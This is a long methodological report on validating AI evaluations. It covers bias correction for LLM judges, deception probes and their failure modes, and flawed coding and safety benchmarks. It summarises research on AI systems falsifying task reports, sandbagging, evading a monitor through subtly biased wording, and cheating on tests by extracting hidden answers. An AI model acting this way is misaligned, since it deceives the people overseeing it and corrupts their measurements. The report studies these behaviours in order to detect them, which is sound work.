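Suppose the judge of the mathematics problems has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 on B, and still 0.90 for both on A. J is 0.80 for each system, so ΔJ is 0. But the judge is more lenient with B, whose raw score is 0.59 against A's 0.58. The shared correction gives B 0.61 and A 0.60. Both the raw and corrected scores wrongly rank B above A, and ΔJ would not reveal the error however many expert labels were used.

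Evaluators should therefore compare J, sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's figures for the mathematics questions show why. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.06 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from −0.10 to −0.02, which excludes 0. The interval for ΔJ included 0.

His reporting checklist asks for most of what readers would need to see this, including each system's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, the correction method, the size of the validation set and whether the systems shared it. If the diagnostics look bad, he advises weakening the claim and warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

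### Testing a system against a fixed limit

Evaluators sometimes want to know whether one system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that uses an imperfect judge and caps the chance of wrongly certifying a system, for example at 5%. The test converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags, then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

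In the earlier example of the honesty judge and the regulator's 5% limit on lying, the judge would flag 13.5% of answers from a system exactly at the limit. With 1,000 judged answers and the researchers' validation set of 200, the allowance for uncertainty is about 4.2 percentage points, so a system passes only if the judge flags fewer than 9.3% of its answers. The judge wrongly flags about 10% of honest answers, so even a perfectly honest system would usually fail.

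In this case, testing the system directly takes experts much less work. If they read 59 random answers and find no lies, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the system lies on fewer than 5% of items (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A system that lies on 1% of items would pass this test only about 55% of the time, so experts would normally read more answers, but they still wouldn't need the judge.

Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test detects safe systems more often than human labels alone, which include a judge that is good enough for the limit in question. They found that every practical method fell well short of a test given the judge's exact error rates. Prediction-powered methods were better than their test at detecting safe systems. Feng and colleagues accept this because their test makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps evaluators choose between judges.

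### A judge that reported no failures

Correction also requires the judge to report some failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate, built around a language-model judge, was supposed to catch bad conversations. People who read the transcripts of one batch found nine recurring problems. The gate had caught two of them, a recall (or sensitivity) of 22%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the gate reported no failures.

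When the raw failure rate is 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus 1, which can't be positive, so the corrected rate is 0 or below however many defects there are. If the gate had reported failures in 10% of conversations, then with a sensitivity of 0.20 the formula would give a true rate of 50% at perfect specificity, or 33% at a specificity of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure specificity, and their sensitivity refers to recurring problems rather than single conversations, so these figures only show how large the undercount could be.

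The language model itself had found many of the problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described errors in the customer's basket or in confirming the order, and 113 of those were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. The gate ignored the form anyway and could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. No statistical correction could have recovered the information the software discarded, but reading a few transcripts was enough to show that the gate didn't work.

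A recall near one fifth may not be typical, because the study covers one company's agent and many difficult situations were deliberately included in the test conversations. The human readers missed defects too. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

### Correct a weak judge, or refuse it

The case for correcting a weak judge is that PPI++ makes using one nearly harmless, so evaluators may as well use whatever information the judge provides. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates (2025)* supports this. On four collections of short texts, two correction methods came closer on average to the results of full expert labelling than a small expert sample did, though the method that did better overall was less consistent. Correction may also save money on judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM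 Judge? (2026)*, where the task was to find the best few items in a set, a cheap judge with its bias corrected was better value than a frontier model for most levels of accuracy, although only the frontier model found all the best items.

The case for refusing is that a weak judge contributes very little. For a system that is right half the time and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the largest share of expert labels that PPI++ can save is J squared:

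| J | Expert labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate at its task than the evaluated system is at its own, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most for the newest systems, which may be better than any available judge.

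The share of labels a judge saves can shrink even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 0.90, the judge can save up to 63% of the labels for a system that is right 60% of the time, but only up to 39% for one that is right 90% of the time.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also grouped items by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful when labels are scarce, but too small to make a judge with a J near 0 usable.

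Leaving the judge out of the score seems better when J is low for any of the systems compared. Evaluators need expert labels for every system's outputs to correct the judge properly, and with a weak judge those labels provide nearly all the information in the corrected score. Publishing the experts' result alone is simpler, and readers can't mistake thousands of automated verdicts for thousands of observations. If J is high for every system, PPI++ with expert labels on a random sample from each is worth the extra work.

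The judge is good enough on A's and B's solutions to the mathematics problems to be worth correcting. To reduce the margin of error on the gap to 5 points, the researchers would need about 750 expert labels per system without the judge. With PPI++, they would need about 360, plus 3,600 solutions that only the judge grades. If they can get expert labels for only one system, they can't safely correct the comparison, and should claim a winner only if the raw gap is larger than any plausible difference in the judge's error rates.

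## Validating probes that read a model's internal activations

If experts can label a sample of answers for the target property, evaluators can validate a probe the same way they would validate a judge. But evaluators often want a probe because the property doesn't show in the output, and then experts can't label the answers by reading them.

### How a probe produces a score

The logistic regression described earlier makes a linear probe, and its formula is:

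score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. If z is 2, the score is 0.88, and if z is −2, it is 0.12. In the earlier recipe, the training labels record whether the model was told to be honest or dishonest.

The wording of that instruction affected probe performance more than any other choice tested. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other choice explained more than 3%. In a second, larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%. Two groups that both report a "deception probe" may therefore be measuring different things because they phrased one sentence differently.

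That recipe averages the token scores, which can hide a single false sentence in a long reply. Using the highest token score instead lets one odd word determine the whole reply's score.

### AUROC and the missing threshold

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for detecting lies scores three lies at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and an uninformative one has 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the answers backwards.

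An evaluation score needs a threshold for deciding which answers count as lies, but AUROC doesn't depend on one. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three lies without a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.9 catches none, but the AUROC is 0.83 either way. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, one of the standard probes had an AUROC of 0.854 on a set of answers from a Qwen model but a balanced accuracy of only 0.500, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. That balanced accuracy is equivalent to a Youden's J of 0, which is no better than flagging every answer or none.

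Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, give enough detail to show how the choice of threshold affects a score. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added some pressure or obstacle. A language-model judge then compared each agent's report to the user with the log of what the agent had done. The researchers trained a probe to recognise falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the log contradicts, and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini agents. The judge had found falsification in 37 of these runs (11%), and the probe's AUROC was 0.979.

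| Threshold (false alarms per neutral turn) | Falsified runs caught | Other runs flagged | Falsification rate the probe would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | at most 7 of 295 | 2–4% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | at most 14 of 295 | 6–11% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | no useful limit | at least 11% |

The last two columns were calculated for this report. The false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and a run has many turns, but the AUROC limits how many whole runs a threshold can wrongly flag. Pairing each falsified run with each other run gives 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the falsified run scores lower in about 229 of them (2.1%). At the 2% threshold, 16 falsified runs score too low to be caught. Each wrongly flagged run scores higher than all 16, so it accounts for at least 16 of the 229 pairs. The threshold can therefore wrongly flag at most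 14 runs (229 ÷ 16, rounded down).

The same probe, with the same excellent AUROC, could therefore give a falsification rate of 2% or of more than 11%. The share caught at the 2% threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 37 runs (95% interval about 41% to 71%).

The probe in this study read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the transcripts were replayed through it, rather than those of the agents that wrote the reports. Outsiders can therefore use the method on agents whose activations they can't access. But the probe can only pick up what is in the transcript, so it is closer to a text classifier than to a reading of the agent's own state.

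### Accurate about the wrong property

A layer can have thousands of activations, and a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on new items guards against some of this overfitting. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a further check, the control task, which trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those as on the real property, its accuracy is better evidence of how easily it learns than of what the model represents.

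Control tasks don't help when a probe has learned a real feature but is labelled as measuring a different one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this in a simple game. The model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
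| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training a truth probe only on these conversations uses the same labels as training a probe for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so the more closely the probe tracks the required answer, the further its AUROC as a truth detector falls below 0.5.

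In the main experiment, a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. The probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 as a truth detector on rival conversations, averaged over three separately trained models. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second probe had about twice as many training examples and some of them were labelled lies. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have found a copy of it. Even so, the first probe's low AUROC didn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

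Honest conversations alone could not have revealed the problem. In a further experiment with another model, two probes both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same rival conversations, the probe retrained for the prompt in use had an AUROC of 0.080, while a fixed probe from a different prompt had an AUROC of 0.986. Evaluators who retrain a probe for every model or prompt can therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

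The remedy is to test the probe on cases that would be labelled differently under each possible meaning of its labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes a case in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard deception probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This error would not appear in a validation set where every truthful answer came from a model whose role called for honesty.

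### The validation dilemma

Evaluators most need probes for properties they can't observe directly, but those probes are the hardest to validate because evaluators have little to compare the readings with.

The dilemma is mild for a probe whose only purpose is to save labour, since experts can still check a sample of its verdicts. It becomes severe when no amount of expert time would settle the question, which may be the case for a model's intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that deception detectors are in this position. Their argument has four premises:

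1. The most important use of a detector is to catch strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Other misleading habits, such as flattery, show in behaviour, so developers can measure and reduce them without a detector.
2. Testing a detector requires examples that someone can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.
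3. Those labels depend on what the model believes and wants, because the same false statement can be part of a plan, a trained habit or a mistake.
4. The examples that researchers have now rarely settle what a model believes and wants.

It follows that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, even if it does.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Smith and colleagues support with cases. In one, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to fool the monitor or had acquired a habit of harsher wording with no plan behind it, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct.

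Role-play causes another difficulty, because a model that lies in character may be writing fiction, with no more intent to deceive than an actor has. In a scenario from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. It lied to the President, but it also narrated its own posture and steady voice as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI researchers. This is only suggestive, since the question itself may have prompted the idea of a test.

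Prompts may also change what a model believes. After researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept that identity unless they presented strong evidence against it or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts the model's statements about itself elsewhere.

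These cases reflect the general difficulty of inferring what a language model believes from its behaviour. Observers can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and a chatbot only produces text, so they have no separate actions to test its words against.

An alternative to detecting intent is to detect statements that the model believes to be false. For many plain facts, repeated neutral questions like those in the MASK benchmark can establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but say that role-play and changed beliefs cause problems here as well. They are right about scenarios with elaborate personas, but for ordinary factual questions without a persona, the approach seems good enough to build a validation set on,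 provided that the score is then called something like "knowingly false statements". Such a detector would still miss deception by omission, because every statement in a misleading report can be true. In *AgentDecept*, for example, an agent reported the songs it had added to a playlist but left out that it had abandoned the removals the user had asked for.

Another proposal takes labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a validation set built this way contains only deception that the model has put in writing, so the probe may have learned to recognise talk about deceiving. Models that deceive without writing about it would count as honest.

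Smith and colleagues say that a probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. They object to acting on such a probe, for instance by delaying a release, when nobody has been able to test it on that behaviour. This objection is decisive for a published score, which is supposed to report what someone has measured.

### Prompted lies

Prompting a model to lie is the easiest substitute for observing deception. Several studies have tested whether detectors trained on some prompted lies can detect others, with mostly poor results.

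*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. Like the MASK benchmark, it looked for answers under pressure that contradicted a model's neutral answer. Its detectors were Gemma 3 models trained to answer whether the assistant in a conversation had lied, not activation probes. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included. On other types, the AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models without training. Whether the training transferred depended on how similar the lies were on the surface. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

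Incorrect labels may explain part of the failure. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. In the category where models defend their own earlier answers, 46% changed. GPT-5's accuracy on this task is unproven. It agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, and each of these figures is based on ten examples or fewer.

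*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained activation probes on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest of the same dataset. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A standard probe that had seen none of the datasets averaged only 0.689, so most of the near-perfect figures must reflect features of the particular dataset.

Choosing the single best probe for general use raised the average by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset, such as one trained on instructions about concealment or about lying under pressure, raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The second figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers picked each probe using the same data on which they scored it. They ran a fairer test on artificial datasets with a known type of deception. The probe designed for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases,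 but was among the top three in only 8. In another fairer test, they picked the best probe on half of a real dataset, and it came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but by an uncertain amount, and the evaluator has to know the type in advance.

Each of the five linear probes EleutherAI tested ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset, by more than chance would explain. This is worse than weak transfer, because a score built on such a probe would rate a more honest system as less honest. EleutherAI's best text-based method, which used a small language model as a judge, reached an average AUROC of 0.926 in the contest. Adding information from inside the models raised this only to 0.945. Most of that information was the model's own yes-or-no assessment of its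 reply, and the method used a probe only in certain cases.

Prompted lies are therefore useful for rejecting a probe. If a probe fails on types of lie it wasn't trained on, its output shouldn't be used as a general honesty score. Passing shows that the probe recognises several kinds of prompted lie, and evaluators should list those kinds alongside the score.

### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can also train a model to have the property, so that they know the answer from how they trained it. The best feature of this approach is that it allows a blind test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some trained to mislead evaluators and the others harmless. A second team of auditors had to tell which were which.

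The auditors' deception probes gave a correct signal on one of the misleading models, but they also raised false alarms over odd but harmless habits that the first team had given models, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors found the probes hard to interpret, to calibrate on control data and to validate, which made even the correct result difficult to trust. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across the practice and final rounds, too few to estimate error rates. The harmless decoys are still worth copying, because a validation set that contrasts deceptive models with ordinary ones would not have shown that double negatives could set off the probe.

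Training a model to say false things doesn't guarantee that it has learned to deceive. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may only have learned to respond to the name, in which case a probe would detect that response rather than deception. Researchers have tried to address this by training models on invented documents until the models seem to believe a false fact, so that they can study lies about it. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to check whether the belief took hold, using the same questions and comparisons as for any other model. It doesn't always take hold, especially if the fact is implausible.

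### Changing the activations

A third substitute is a causal test. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and researchers can add that direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction affects that behaviour.

Jayabahu tried this in the secret-bit game. In the model that lied to every rival, the accurate probe read the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at strengths greater than the activations' typical size. In a version of the game where the model lied because of an instruction, Jayabahu compared the two probes' directions at one layer, using rival conversations in which the true bit was 1. Adding the accurate probe's direction at different strengths moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. The probe trained only on allies was worse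 at detecting the truth, but adding its direction moved the share between 16% and 93%.

Intervening on a probe's direction can't replace checking the probe against reference labels. A probe can read a property correctly from a direction that has little effect on the model's answers. A large effect doesn't show that the direction represents the property either, because adding the direction may simply push the model towards answering "1", whatever the truth. These experiments are valuable for testing claims about what causes a behaviour, but an evaluation score usually measures only whether the behaviour occurred.

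### Predicting what comes to light later

The most promising substitute is to record the probe's verdicts in advance and compare them with what evaluators eventually find. Some properties are unknown when the system answers but become known later, for example when someone reruns an agent's analysis or a customer finds that a refund never arrived. This approach also fits Smith and colleagues' definition of belief, which counts a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does.

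In an invented example, an agent writes 1,000 reports about its work. A text judge passes 900 of them, and a probe flags 50 of those 900. Experts then redo the work behind all 900.

| Reports the judge passed | Number | False when checked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Not flagged | 850 | 17 (2%) |

The probe caught 20 of the 37 false reports that the judge had missed, with 30 false alarms. This table shows that the probe adds information the text judge lacked, which is the strongest reason to use a probe. A high AUROC alone can't show that.

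The test is fair only if the researchers fix the probe and its threshold before anyone knows the outcomes. Experts also have to check the reports that the probe didn't flag, or they would never find the other 17. The test shows that the probe predicts false reports, but not that it detects intent, since an agent can also be wrong by mistake. The test reduces the dilemma without removing it, because a deception that nobody uncovers can't appear in the table.

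### What a probe has to show before it enters a score

A probe that counts towards a score should meet the same standards as a judge, with a stated threshold and separate error rates for each system. The false-alarm rate needs particular care when the property is rare. To claim with 95% confidence that a probe wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest answers, evaluators need to test it on about 300 honest answers with no false alarms (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05).

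The validation set also has to include the kinds of cases that revealed flaws in the probes above: honest mistakes, open fiction, truthful answers in roles that call for lying, harmless oddities of style, and at least one type of lie absent from training. Results for each type should appear separately, because a good average can hide a type on which the probe ranks answers backwards. Finally, the probe should catch failures that a text judge misses. Otherwise, the judge is the better choice because it is simpler to check and works on every system.

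A probe trained on one model generally doesn't work on another, because the two models' activations don't correspond to each other. Comparing systems therefore requires a separate probe and threshold for each. There is no reason to expect separately trained probes to make errors at the same rates, so evaluators should start by assuming differential error.

In the running example of systems A and B, the probe scored A at 80 and B at 70 for honesty. The research group can compare its verdicts with the experts' labels on the 200 answers they read, which included 25 lies from each system. Suppose the results are these:

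| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Honest answers flagged | 5 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
| Youden's J | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Honesty score on these answers | 80 | 70 |

The experts found the same number of lies from both systems, so on these answers the whole 10-point gap comes from the probe's errors. It missed more of A's lies than B's and wrongly flagged more of B's honest answers than A's. With so few lies, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the group still has no evidence that the 10-point gap is real, so it should take the probe out of the composite. The average of the experts' and the judge's scores is then 75.5 for A and 72.0 for B, and A's lead falls from 5.7 points to 3.5.

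The group can still publish the probe's results beside the score. It can do this for any probe that has passed some but not all of these tests, as long as it reports the threshold, the share of answers flagged for each system and the types of lie on which it tested the probe. Experts can also use the flags to decide which answers to read. If a system's score is high but the probe flags far more of its answers than usual, experts should read those answers before anyone relies on the score.

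A probe for a property that nobody can observe, now or later, should stay outside the score however well it does on prompted examples. Its label should describe what the researchers know, for instance "answers whose activations resemble those that follow an instruction to lie". That wording also avoids implying that the probe would catch a system that is sincerely wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes a model that knows its conduct is harmful and hides this from one that believes its harmful conduct is good. Even a perfect deception probe would not flag the second model, because it isn't lying.

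## Whether a correct label measures the property the score is named for

Coding benchmarks are the clearest example of how a correct label can fail to measure the target property. Running the test suite shows whether a solution passed, but people can still disagree about what passing means.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a bug report or feature request (an "issue") and the project's code from before the fix. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

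OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and later had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that the issue didn't mention. One suite required a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution failed if it used any other name. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One suite checked three separate fixes, but the issue described only one.

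The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated earlier. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means about 95 failures, so flawed tests may explain much of what looked like room for improvement.

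A pass can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the issue never mentioned, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's later release notes.

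OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the test suites check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound by that estimate, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones.

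### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test suite checks only whether code works, but many people read a coding score as a sign of how useful a system would be on a real project. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this reading. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

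METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test-suite scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

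The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent when judging human and AI changes. If they recognised some of the old human fixes, the 68% is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How much the gap matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which is irrelevant to a score for fixing bugs but important to a score for producing code a project can use. They rejected others because the change broke something else or didn't fix the issue, and those rejections matter to both scores. Style alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the systems' scores were still about half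 of their test-suite scores.

### Passes obtained by cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

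| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. One problem is that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Another is that the three ways of scoring cheating measure different things. Counting it as success measures the ability to pass by any means. Counting it as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, so a model that could have solved a task honestly gets no credit if it cheats. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating estimates honest ability only if the remaining tasks are similar to the ones removed, and doing so left METR with no data on several of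 the most informative long tasks.

To choose how to treat cheating in the score, evaluators have to decide which property they want to measure, preferably before they see the results. A more accurate cheating detector would not settle that choice.

### Four kinds of evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. Researchers assess it with several kinds of evidence, and Caban applies four of them to AI evaluation.

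| Evidence | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the whole property | A score for using software tools that only counts successful calls to other programs leaves out most of the skill |
| Criterion | Whether the score matches an outcome outside the test | Maintainers accept the code of systems that score well on coding tests |
| Convergent | Whether the score rises with other measures of the same property | Two tests of compliance with harmful requests rank models similarly |
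| Discriminant | Whether the score stays separate from measures of other properties | An honesty score doesn't simply follow general knowledge |

When a judge and experts apply the same instructions to the same items, their agreement shows only that the judge applies the instructions correctly, so it belongs in none of these rows.

Benchmarks can have large gaps in content. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. He also cites airline-booking tasks on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Running a do-nothing system through a benchmark is an easy way to find this kind of fault and needs no experts.

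### Borsboom's account and Kane's

Measurement theorists disagree about what this evidence has to establish. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and a rise in temperature makes the liquid expand.

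Kane instead asks whether people can justify a particular interpretation and use of the scores. They have to set out each inference that leads from a performance to a conclusion or decision, then check that the chain is complete and each step is plausible. A score can be valid for one use but not for another.

If the most honest AI systems also happened to give the shortest answers, an evaluator could rank systems for honesty by counting words. On Borsboom's account, the word count wouldn't measure honesty, however well the two correlated, because honesty doesn't cause the short answers. On Kane's account, the evaluator could defend the count as a rough predictor of honesty, given good evidence that the correlation would hold for the systems being ranked. That would be hard to show, since a developer could break the correlation by training a dishonest system to be brief.

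The professional standards for educational and psychological testing are closer to Kane's view. According to Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), they define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and treat interpretation and use as one idea. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* objects that these are two incompatible concerns. Evidence about what a score means does not show that a given use of it is justified.

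Before counting the judge's labels towards the honesty score for systems A and B, a follower of Borsboom would want evidence that honesty is a real tendency of these systems, one that shows up across topics and kinds of pressure. The researchers would also have to show that this tendency affects the score. They could train one copy of A to be more honest and another to know more facts, then check that only the first copy's score rises. They would need to confirm without using the score that the first copy had become more honest.

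A follower of Kane would want support for each step in an argument like this:

1. The judge's verdict on an answer is the one an expert would reach.
2. The 1,000 items fairly represent the situations in which a system might lie.
3. A system that lies less on these items also lies less in ordinary use.
4. The difference between A and B is large enough to justify choosing one over the other.

The validation set supports only the first step. If the group cannot support the third step, it can still publish the result as a lying rate on these 1,000 items, but it shouldn't recommend A to buyers as the more honest system.

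Kane's approach is the more practical guide to using a score because it helps evaluators identify missing evidence. But evaluators can satisfy it by making very modest claims while readers still take the score's name literally. Borsboom's conditions are stricter on this point, perhaps too strict for broad properties such as "safety", which probably isn't a single attribute. Still, a score named after one attribute implies that the attribute exists, so evaluators should test that claim or choose a narrower name.

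### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied Borsboom's first condition to HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, by asking whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets seem to target this tendency, but on three of them models passed 92–94% of items on average, leaving too little variation to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, with an average pass rate of 67%. The data covered 81 models and 398 items.

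The first test used a formula from item response theory that predicts whether a model will pass an item, given the model's ability and the item's properties, such as its difficulty. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. If one tendency drives the results, a single ability score per model should predict the hidden results about as well as several scores would. The researchers measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower when the formula gives a higher probability to what happened.

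| Ability scores per model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one per subject area | 0.255 | 77% |

The last column converts the log-loss into a probability (e^−0.322 ≈ 0.72). Three scores predicted better than one in all five random splits of the data. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on longer scenarios, but only at 0.45 with ability on copyright items, which ask a model to reproduce protected text. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model can reproduce a text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

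With the 100 copyright items removed, separate scores for direct requests and longer scenarios still predicted better than one score, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 75% to 76%. The audit is therefore strong evidence that copyright items don't belong in a refusal score, but much weaker evidence that the other items measure different tendencies. With enough data, most tests show more than one dimension, and models will often rank in a broadly similar order on two abilities that correlate at 0.79.

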